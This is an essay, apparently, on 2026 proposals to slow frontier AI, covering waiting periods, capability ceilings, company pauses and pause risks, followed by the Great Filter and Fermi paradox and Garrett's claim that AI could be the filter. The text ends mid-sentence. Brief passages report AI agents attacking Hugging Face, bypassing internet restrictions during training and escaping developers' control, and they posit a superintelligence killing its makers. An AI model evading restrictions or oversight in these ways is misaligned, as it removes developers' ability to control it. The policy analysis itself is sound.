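If a company finished a new model every 120 days and immediately used it to help develop the next, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 210 days and reduce the number of generations a year by 43%. The effect would be smaller in practice, since older models could keep helping during the wait. If AI later shortened the cycle to ten days, the same wait would reduce the number of generations by 90%, from about 36 a year to fewer than four. The rule would therefore matter most when AI was improving itself fastest.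 Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit capability directly. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a ceiling and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. One way to define the ceiling is by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely options. When OpenAI tested its models on its own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 2.7 and GPT-4 about 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 2, though he doesn't know what they would be.

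Perplexity would be awkward to use in a treaty because companies measure it on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless endorsed thresholds of this kind on 30 November. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that they proposed no way to enforce the limits.

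| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Time, ideally used to agree on audited safety rules |
| 2025 statement | Building superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced AI, large unmonitored computers and research on better algorithms | No end date | Nothing automatic |
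| Amodei | Use of a new model to build its successor, and further advances without safeguards | 60 to 90 days for each model, or longer | The end of the wait, and proof of adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI's leaders | Progress past an agreed level of capability | No fixed term | Proof of adequate safeguards |

A deadline is easy to check, but it may arrive before researchers have learnt anything useful. A condition avoids that problem, but someone has to decide when developers have met it. If scientific consensus meant that 90% of experts agreed, just over 10% of them could keep a ban going forever. If it meant 60%, the ban could end while 40% still expected a disaster.

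### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause covered part of its reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks. OpenAI began a second pause in late September, covering training and testing of its most capable models, because an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions. Two months later, outsiders still couldn't tell whether that pause had ended.

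OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the news broke. The next models may be held back longer. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public.

Musk expects companies to hold models back in this way while their research continues at full speed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding a model back protects the public from people who would misuse it. It protects much less against a model escaping its developers' control, because that can happen before release, as it did with OpenAI's agents during testing and training.

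Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, from November until at least January. No incident prompted the delay, and the company used it to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models.

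Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check much of this. The company chose the original date, the new date and the standard for deciding when to resume. It had already mentioned the delay to investors in October, and it released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

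Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, and OpenAI has promised to let evaluators in too. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show could confirm that a training run started in January, but might miss a smaller one in December.

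Governments have not limited the pace of development. On 25 September, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a series of talks on superintelligence. Four days later Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee in each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

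These steps may still be a useful start. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 did not limit any weapons either, but the two countries signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. However, companies expect AI to change a great deal in much less time than that.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly. The charge is partly fair, because The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy. Those limits could give American companies more time to be careful, but they also make it harder to persuade China that a joint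 slowdown would be fair.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom favours a short pause at the right moment, but he lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

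Several objections to pausing concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Unheeded warnings may also discredit the people who gave them if no disaster follows. Amodei thinks that the 2023 letter came too early, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the models of that time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology in bacteria.

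The letter does not seem to have discredited later calls for caution, though. Three years after companies ignored it, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported a slower pace, although the incidents of 2026 probably had more to do with that than the letter did.

Amodei now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on how productive the research is. If it lowers the risk by 10% a year, two years would bring a 20% risk down to about 16%. Halving the risk in that time would take a reduction of about 29% a year. At 10% a year, Anthropic's six-week delay would lower a 20% risk only to 19.8%, so the delay can matter much only if research is unusually productive now or if other companies copy it.

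So far no rival has matched Anthropic's delay. Bostrom also worries that a pause in one place will shift the work to less careful developers, or to militaries if the rules exempt national security. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It probably would have released them anyway, so the releases aren't evidence that Anthropic's delay shifted work elsewhere. But a company that pauses alone can't count on its rivals to pause too.

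Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But leads are short. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. If he is right, a six-week pause could use up much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, while American companies that paused together might have several months before China caught up.

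Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his disagreement with people who want a ban is mostly about whether China would join and whether anyone could verify compliance. Otherwise, the disagreement depends on his other two reasons for rejecting a pause, which are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi finds no explanation of that belief in Amodei's essay.

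A pause in training could also lead to a more dangerous leap in capability when training resumes. Suppose the computing power available to a developer doubles every six months. After a two-year halt, the developer could train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one, without having learnt anything from the models it would otherwise have built in between. Better algorithms would make the leap larger still. If the halt went on long enough, people might be able to run dangerous models on home computers, where nobody could control them.

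Lifting a pause gradually could limit the leap in AI capabilities when it ends. Regulators could let each new model use at most twice as much computing power as the last, and require tests before the next doubling. Yudkowsky and Soares would also restrict chips and research on algorithms, which would prevent much of the leap but require far more policing. Anthropic's delay is too short to create much of a backlog. However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has continued its smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time.

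Many accelerationists fear policing most. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He calls the result "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the auditors would come from a network of organisations close to Anthropic, giving the company power over its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation, unlike the accelerationists, but he also doubts that the industry should set its own pace.

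Auditors with ties to Anthropic would have a conflict of interest, which the government could address by choosing and paying the auditors itself. Amodei also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes protecting AI companies from lawsuits if they comply with the new law. State laws and lawsuits would keep some power outside the regulator, but they wouldn't restrain a regulator that was too strict, so companies would also need a right of appeal to the courts.

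The danger of intrusive surveillance grows as the rules cover more computers. Inspectors could watch a few hundred giant data centres without learning much about ordinary people's lives. To find everyone with more than eight powerful chips, they would have to look inside many universities and small businesses. Bostrom fears that a tightly enforced global ban could lead to a totalitarian system, while a loosely enforced one would leave AI to countries willing to cheat. Nobody had the power to enforce any of the pauses in 2026, so they offer no evidence about whether tight enforcement would lead to totalitarianism.

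Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The people in charge might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and by the time they grew old, a younger group with the same preference might have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he worries that it could happen under a single dominant developer or an international body.

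The pauses of 2026 fit that view, since OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic plans to review its own in January. But they are weak evidence about treaties, and not all past suspensions have been temporary. Biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990, but the suspension is still in force. An AI treaty could be written to expire unless governments voted to renew it, though those who still saw a danger would then have to make the case for renewal.

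### Speeding up protection first

Differential development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the pace of everything. The idea is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as their speed. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, whose effect depends on whether it arrives before or after many countries have long-range nuclear missiles.

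This reasoning does not always favour delaying AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should preferably arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to help them control superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares instead suggest first using genetic engineering to produce extraordinarily intelligent people who could help humanity through the transition. Nielsen warns that improving human intelligence might help against a rogue AI but could also create new ways to do harm.

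Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He calls it d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised". Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but doesn't think markets will automatically produce the kinds that protect people. He wants society to put more effort into vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and ways for people to check information without trusting a central authority.

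In 2025 Buterin also suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly approval covering every chip. Officials therefore couldn't shut down one company's chips while leaving a favoured rival's running, which answers part of Le Pogam's objection. But any one of the three bodies could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. The plan would also take years to prepare, because existing chips lack the mechanism.

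Both ideas become harder to apply when the same technology serves attack and defence. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 unknown flaws and an AI system can find 90 of them. If the hospital gets the system a month before criminals do and repairs all 90, criminals who use the same system will find no flaws to exploit. If both get it on the same day and repairs take a month, the criminals have a month to exploit those 90 flaws.

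Differential development clearly implies that defenders should get the system first. But someone has to hold it back from everyone else and decide who counts as a defender. A large hospital would probably qualify, while a volunteer who maintains a free program used by thousands of hospitals might not. That control conflicts with d/acc's commitment to decentralisation. Giving the system to everyone at once would avoid the conflict, but it would favour attackers until repairs were finished.

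Buterin's best answer would be to support technologies that favour defenders even when everyone has them. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a piece of software has no flaws of a certain kind, and AI that writes such proofs could make this much easier. Attackers with the same AI could not find flaws of that kind in software with a sound proof. However, an AI good enough to write the proofs could probably also find flaws in the vast amount of older software that has no proofs. Even in this favourable case, defenders need time to replace that software before attackers exploit it.

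Some attacks may have no good defence. Nielsen calls a cheap, simple method by which a small group could cause a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin", and he thinks the only protection against some of these might be to stop the research that would lead to them. Differential development allows for this because it includes slowing dangerous work, while d/acc would have to rely on something like Buterin's brake. Nobody knows whether people could defend themselves against a superintelligence with harmful goals. If they couldn't, secure software and better vaccines would still be worth having, but they would not make it safe to build one.

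## The Great Filter argument

If science eventually leads every civilisation to something like Nielsen's recipe for ruin, civilisations on other planets should have found theirs long ago, and the sky should look empty, as it does. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was, and people still disagree about the answer.

Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. Many have planets, and many are billions of years older than the Sun, so even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations. Yet we have seen no visitors, confirmed no signals in about 65 years of listening with large radio telescopes, and found no sign of engineering around other stars. This lack of evidence is called the Great Silence, and its conflict with the expectation of many civilisations is the Fermi paradox.

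The economist Robin Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* (1996, revised 1998) draws a conclusion about humanity's future from the lack of any sign of alien civilizations.

### Why somebody should have come

Hanson starts from the fact that life on Earth spreads into every place it can live. A few individuals are enough for this, even if the rest of the species stays put. When imperial China gave up exploration for a time, Europeans explored instead. Most of our descendants might also prefer to stay at home, but some would probably leave if they could, and those who left would have more descendants. Even people who wanted to spend their lives in virtual reality could use more matter and energy to build bigger computers.

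Travel between the stars also looks possible. Hanson thinks that a rich enough society could nearly build slow, self-sufficient starships already, and that self-copying machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram might be feasible within a few centuries. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, calculates how long such probes would take to spread across the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide. If each probe built copies of itself from local rock and sent them on at a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they would need about 20 million years, which is still only about 0.2% of the galaxy's age.

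Settlers would presumably change the places they settled. They might turn asteroids into solar collectors, or surround a star with machinery to catch all its light. But Jupiter is intact, and astronomers can explain what they see in other galaxies without assuming that anyone lives there. Hanson concludes that no civilisation has begun to expand in this way close enough to us, and early enough, for us to have noticed.

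### Dividing up the filter

Something must therefore stop nearly all dead matter from producing an expanding civilisation. Hanson lists nine steps along the way, and at least one of them has to be extremely improbable:

1. The right kind of star system
2. Molecules that copy themselves, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells
4. Complex single cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Organisms with many cells
7. Animals with big brains that use tools
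8. Humanity's present stage
9. Expansion through space

He puts the number of stars in view at a billion trillion, or 10²¹. If none of them has produced an expanding civilisation, the chance that any one star does so can't be much higher than 1 in 10²¹. To show how that could come about, he counts eleven hurdles: about nine hard steps in biology, the right sort of planet, and a final hurdle at which a civilisation must avoid destroying itself or permanently banning colonisation. If one candidate in a hundred gets past each hurdle, the whole filter is 100¹¹, or 10²². Among 10²¹ stars, the expected number of successes is then 0.1, so silence is no surprise. (Bostrom counts about 10²² stars, which would raise the expected number to 1.)

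The past and future hurdles share this total between them. If the past hurdles are harder, the future ones can be easier:

| Stars for each civilisation that reaches our stage | Civilisations like ours among 10²¹ stars | Highest chance of expanding that fits the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1 | No real limit |
| 10²⁰ | 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million | About 1 in a million |
| 10¹¹, or one in each large galaxy | 10 billion | About 1 in 10 billion |

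The more of the filter biology explains, the less must lie in the future. But small changes in the guesses about biology greatly change how much is left. In Hanson's illustration, ten past hurdles with a factor of 100 each multiply to 10²⁰. The total filter is 10²², so humanity has a 1% chance of getting past the last hurdle. If each factor is 160 instead, the past hurdles account for the whole filter. If each is 50, only about one civilisation in 100,000 can get through the last hurdle. Nobody knows whether the evolution of sex was a 1-in-50 or a 1-in-160 event, so we can infer very little about humanity's share of the filter from its total size.

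### Five locks

It might seem that the fossil record could reveal which steps were hard, because hard steps ought to take longer. Hanson explains why this mostly fails. Imagine a burglar who has one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trying numbers at random. He will nearly always run out of time. These are the averages for the rare occasions when he succeeds:

| Dials on the lock | Time it normally takes | Average time when all five open within the hour |
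|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

On average he also has about 14 minutes left at the end. The 10-hour and 100-hour locks each have only a tiny chance of opening in any given minute, and each lock's chance stays the same from minute to minute. When both open within the hour, they tend to take about the same time, although one is ten times as hard.

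Life appeared on Earth within roughly half a billion years of the planet's cooling. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Bostrom quotes, was wrong to infer from this that life must be highly probable because "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops!" As in the lock example, if the later steps were also hard, a planet where life took five billion years to appear would probably have had no time left for observers to evolve.

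Timing gives some idea of how many hard steps there were. If a planet completes n of them in time, each takes on average 1/(n + 1) of the period available, and the time left at the end averages the same. Hanson saw gaps of about 0.3 billion years in the fossil record and estimated seven to nine hard steps. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) returned to the question in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They note that Earth should stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years, out of about 5.4 billion in all. That suggests about four hard steps, whereas the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest twelve or thirteen. They use six as a middle estimate.

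The 1998 essay also uses a shortcut that exaggerates the filter. Hanson gets his factor of 100 by comparing an expected 30 billion years for each biological step with the 0.3 billion it actually took. But only the total time is limited, so a quick step can make up for a slow one. The chance of completing nine such steps within 3 billion years is (3/30)⁹/9!, or about 3 in 10¹⁵, while his shortcut gives 1 in 10¹⁸. The steps would have to average about 70 billion years each for the chance to be that low.

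### How hard the past steps were

Bostrom suggests two signs of a hard step: it happened only once, and it took a long time after everything it needed was in place. Eyes and wings are poor candidates because they evolved several times. The evolution of the complex cells that make up animals and plants is a good candidate, since it seems to have happened once, about 1.8 billion years after simple cells appeared.

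Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose instead that there were no hard steps, and that the timing of human origins depended on when Earth's environment became suitable. Animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of Earth's history the air contained very little of it. A change that happened only once need not have been improbable, because the first organisms to make it may have taken all the available space and left no room for others to evolve the same way.

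*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* accepts that a slowly changing environment could explain why complex life came late, but it prefers hard steps, partly because they also explain why nobody has found other civilisations. This is a fair reason to believe in hard steps, but it makes them less reassuring. Someone who believes in past hard steps for this reason can't then treat them as independent evidence that the filter lies behind us.

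If Mills and colleagues are right, planets a few billion years older than Earth have had plenty of time to produce civilisations. Our failure to detect any would then mean that suitable planets are extremely rare or that something stops civilisations later. Their proposal would be encouraging for the search for alien signals but worrying for humanity's chances of lasting.

Two proposals from 2026 place very difficult steps in the past. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that the hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. A cell reads its genes with molecules that it builds by reading its genes, so the code and the molecules that read it had to develop together and stay matched despite recurring errors. Prokopenko and colleagues see a similar circularity in language, and use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of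 evolutionary paths leads through either step. Their argument explains why these steps might be hard, but it doesn't estimate the chance that a planet gets past them.

*Pathways of early evolution from the perspectives of a riboreplisome* (2026) divides early evolution into twelve steps and measures each by how much information a working molecule needs. The first step needs 40 bits and the second 25, while the other ten need 8 to 12 each and can build on earlier steps. Forty bits corresponds to about one molecule in a trillion. Experimenters have searched pools of 10¹⁵ random RNA molecules, and such a pool would contain about a thousand of the right kind. How hard the first step was on the early Earth therefore depends on how many molecules were available, which nobody knows.

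### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Life on another planet would be much better evidence. In 1996 a team led by David McKay reported possible traces of microbes in a Martian meteorite, and Hanson pointed out that this would be ominous if the microbes had arisen independently. Two origins of life around one star would mean that the early steps were easy, so the filter would have to be at a later step. Bostrom wrote that "dead rocks and lifeless sands" would lift his spirits. In his view, fossil bacteria would be bad news, and the fossil of something like a vertebrate would be the worst news ever printed, because it would rule out nearly every past step as the filter.

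The news about bacteria would be worse the more of the filter someone had placed at the origin of life. In Hanson's illustration, the origin of life accounts for a factor of only 100. If that whole factor moved to steps still ahead of us, humanity's chance of getting through them would fall from 1% to 1 in 10,000. But some of it could move to steps that came after the origin of life and are already behind us, such as the evolution of complex cells, which might have been harder than anyone thought. The discovery should therefore make people more worried about the future without convincing them that it is hopeless.

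In September 2025 NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had found a possible sign of ancient microbes in a rock beside a dried-up river channel on Mars. The rock has spots containing iron minerals that microbes on Earth can produce, but these minerals can also form without life. Scientists will probably need to study the sample in a laboratory on Earth to determine how they formed, and the sample is still on Mars.

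Bostrom's argument needs life that began independently of life on Earth, so proof of Martian life would not be enough by itself. Impacts have knocked pieces of Mars into space, and some have landed on Earth, so microbes could have travelled between the planets inside them. If Martian life used the same genetic code as ours, it would probably be a relative, and we would learn little from it about how easily life begins. Hanson also considers whether life came from outside the solar system. The early steps would then have had perhaps ten billion more years to occur, which makes it more plausible that they were very hard.

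### How much anyone knows about the odds

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the silence should never have surprised anyone. They start from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R × f(p) × n × f(l) × f(i) × f(c) × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f(p) is the fraction of those stars with planets, and n is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The term f(l) is the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, f(i) is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and f(c) is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

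People usually put a single best guess in for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues use a simple example to show how badly this can mislead. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. A best guess of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because some draws include a few very small factors that make the product tiny.

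They then do the same with the real equation. They first recombine other researchers' published guesses at random, and then use their own ranges for each factor. The last two rows show how their own result changes when they take account of evidence:

| | Median N | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 100 | 30% | 10% |
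| Their own ranges | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| After finding nothing around 1,000 stars | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
| After finding no sign of settlers nearby | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 99.6% | 85% |

With their own ranges, the average N is 27 million but the median is below one, because a few very crowded galaxies pull the average up. Someone who looked only at the average would expect many civilizations.

Most of this depends on the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues model our knowledge of it as a bell curve centred on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This implies a probability of about one in three that life starts on fewer than one in 10²² habitable planets, which is rare enough for us to be alone even if every other factor is as favourable as possible. If the standard deviation were five orders of magnitude, that probability would fall to about 1 in 200,000.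 The result therefore depends heavily on the claim that chemists know almost nothing about how often life starts. Sandberg and colleagues defend this claim by pointing out that the chance of assembling a working molecule at random falls exponentially with its size, so a small error in the size needed produces a huge error in the chance.

That seems a reasonable description of present knowledge, though it could change quickly. It also helps locate the filter. When evidence shows that a product is smaller than expected, the estimates of its least certain factors should fall the most. Accounting for the failed searches and the absence of alien settlers lowers the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median for how long civilisations last by no more than a factor of about two. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak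 evidence that humanity will soon die out.

They add that the conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that arose independently on Mars might achieve much of that reduction. Their paper therefore shows that Bostrom's argument about Mars has little force until somebody finds such life, but it doesn't refute the argument.

### Quiet, hidden or out of range

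Perhaps other civilisations exist and we have missed them. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model planets that move at random between four stages, from no life to a "Space Age" in which a civilisation can send and receive signals. They calculate the chance that a signal would have reached Earth during our 65 years of listening. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance is below 42% even if habitable planets are common. If life usually needs about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as it did here, the median is below 6%.

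If Earth is typical, we should therefore expect to hear nothing. Spahn and Teufl consider a signal range of hundreds of light years generous, and by their formula there are only about two million stars within 500 light years. But their model leaves out travel, so it explains the radio silence but not the absence of settlers, on which Hanson's argument mainly depends. In the table above, finding nothing around 1,000 stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy by one percentage point, while finding no settlers makes it nearly certain.

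Aliens might also be hiding from us, as zookeepers might hide from animals. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) argues that if civilisations are common, this "zoo hypothesis" is the most plausible reason we have not noticed them, because otherwise it is odd that nobody interfered with Earth for billions of years. The only other answer it finds viable is that civilisations have never been common.

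Hanson points out that the zoo hypothesis requires everyone to keep the rule over vast distances, and that one rebel could use the energy of a single star to send a signal detectable across the visible universe. Bostrom can't rule the hypothesis out but sets it aside for a similar reason: one expansionist civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy. Universal obedience would be easier to believe in if all other civilisations descended from the first one to spread, and that one had imposed the rule from the start. Even then, something would have to keep the rule in force for millions of years.

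A simpler possibility is that civilisations expand without making much visible difference. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the usual assumption that an expanding civilisation would be conspicuous. Quiet expansion would help explain why distant galaxies look natural. It would do less to explain why our own solar system looks untouched, unless the settlers also had no use for a planet like Earth or for much of the material around it.

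### Aliens that have not reached us yet

Hanson and colleagues offer an explanation in which expanding civilisations exist but are far away. They start by asking why humanity appeared so early. If a planet needs n hard steps to produce a civilisation, its chance of completing them in time rises with the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future. By their calculation, more than 99% should arise after today unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and planets that stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

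Their answer is that a civilisation like ours can arise only before the arrival of what they call "grabby" aliens, which spread at a large fraction of the speed of light and leave no room for anyone new. We don't see them coming because they travel close behind their own light. If aliens a billion light years away began spreading at 80% of the speed of light, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, they would arrive only 250 million years after we first saw them.

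By the paper's estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. So this model still has a Great Filter, because it takes an enormous number of stars to produce one expanding civilisation.

The model has only three parameters, which can be estimated from the history of life on Earth, today's date and the absence of visible aliens. Because those facts are used to fit the model, its agreement with them doesn't test it. The puzzle of why humanity appeared so early also nearly disappears if planets around small stars can't support advanced life, perhaps because flares sterilise them. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must develop much as it did on Earth, whereas it might also arise on worlds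 covered by deep oceans. Astronomers may eventually be able to tell whether small stars have habitable planets, which would help test the objection.

The model also quantifies the conflict between hopes for humanity and hopes for contact. We should expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than about 10,000 quiet civilisations, which never expand, for each grabby one. To expect one alive in the galaxy now, there would have to be more than ten million quiet civilisations for each grabby one, assuming that each quiet one lasts a million years. On this model, anyone who gives humanity a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading through space should expect that no other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy.

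### What a future filter would have to do

A future filter has to be extraordinarily reliable. If a million civilisations had arisen in our galaxy and 99% of them had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left, and one would have been enough to settle the galaxy. Temporary collapses couldn't be the filter either, because a civilisation that collapsed a thousand times and took a thousand years to recover each time would lose only a million years. Bostrom thinks asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions are poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to avoid them.

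Nuclear war has a similar weakness as an explanation for the Great Filter. Hanson considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear or ecological disaster. Even that would explain only six of the filter's 21 factors of ten.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling birth rates as the filter. He forecasts that if women averaged 1.35 children each in the long run, the world's population would shrink to ten million by about 2550 and below 10,000 soon after 3000. He thinks that any intelligent species would learn to control its fertility and go the same way. But this would have to happen to every group within every species. If just a million people kept growing by 1% a year, they would number about 145 million after 500 years. Hanson's point about colonists applies here too,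 because future populations will descend from whichever groups keep having children.

Even strong evidence of a future filter would not by itself be evidence of extinction, because such a filter need not kill anyone. A world government that permanently forbade people to leave, or a law of nature that made travel between stars impossible, would also keep the sky silent. Hanson notes that if such travel were impossible, humanity might survive well in its own solar system, and there would be much less silence to explain.

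Hanson thinks that most of the filter probably lies in biology, because he thinks we understand those steps least. Elsewhere in the essay he warns against using whatever we don't understand to fill a gap, and complains that physicists do this with social science. His choice of biology is open to the same complaint. Sandberg and colleagues give a better reason for choosing biology, since they show why the least certain estimates should change most when the sky turns out to be empty.

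Even if biological hurdles account for part of the Great Filter, the rest could still lie ahead of us. Bostrom describes the most plausible way for that to happen. Almost every advanced civilisation would have to discover the same technology and almost always meet disaster as a result. His candidates include nanotechnology weapons, high-energy physics experiments and a superintelligence with destructive goals.

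## Whether advanced AI could be the Great Filter

AI is a natural candidate for a technology that almost every civilisation would discover, because any species that builds computers may go on to build it. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that it is the filter. Garrett is an astronomer at the University of Manchester, and his argument, published in the journal *Acta Astronautica*, goes like this:

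1. Other civilisations arise in our galaxy, and they develop AI and then superintelligence early in their technical history.
2. AI improves much faster than space travel, so superintelligence arrives while everyone still lives on one planet.
3. AI can destroy a civilisation that has only one planet, either by turning a conflict into a nuclear war or by becoming superintelligent and killing its makers.
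4. Nearly all technical civilisations therefore last less than 200 years.

The claim that AI advances faster than space travel fits what has happened on Earth. AI depends mostly on data and computing power, and it can help improve itself, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and what human bodies can endure. Garrett thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away, while a self-sufficient settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries.

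He expects a second planet to help because its inhabitants could survive a disaster on the first and learn from it. That would be true of a nuclear war and probably of an engineered virus, but it is more doubtful for a hostile superintelligence. A radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a system that had defeated everyone on Earth could presumably attack the settlers' computers too.

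### How the lifetime drives the result

Garrett puts his lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes the three astronomical factors together to be about 0.1. For the three factors that cover life, intelligence and technology he uses another 0.1, which he calls optimistic. The number of civilisations in the galaxy at any time is then

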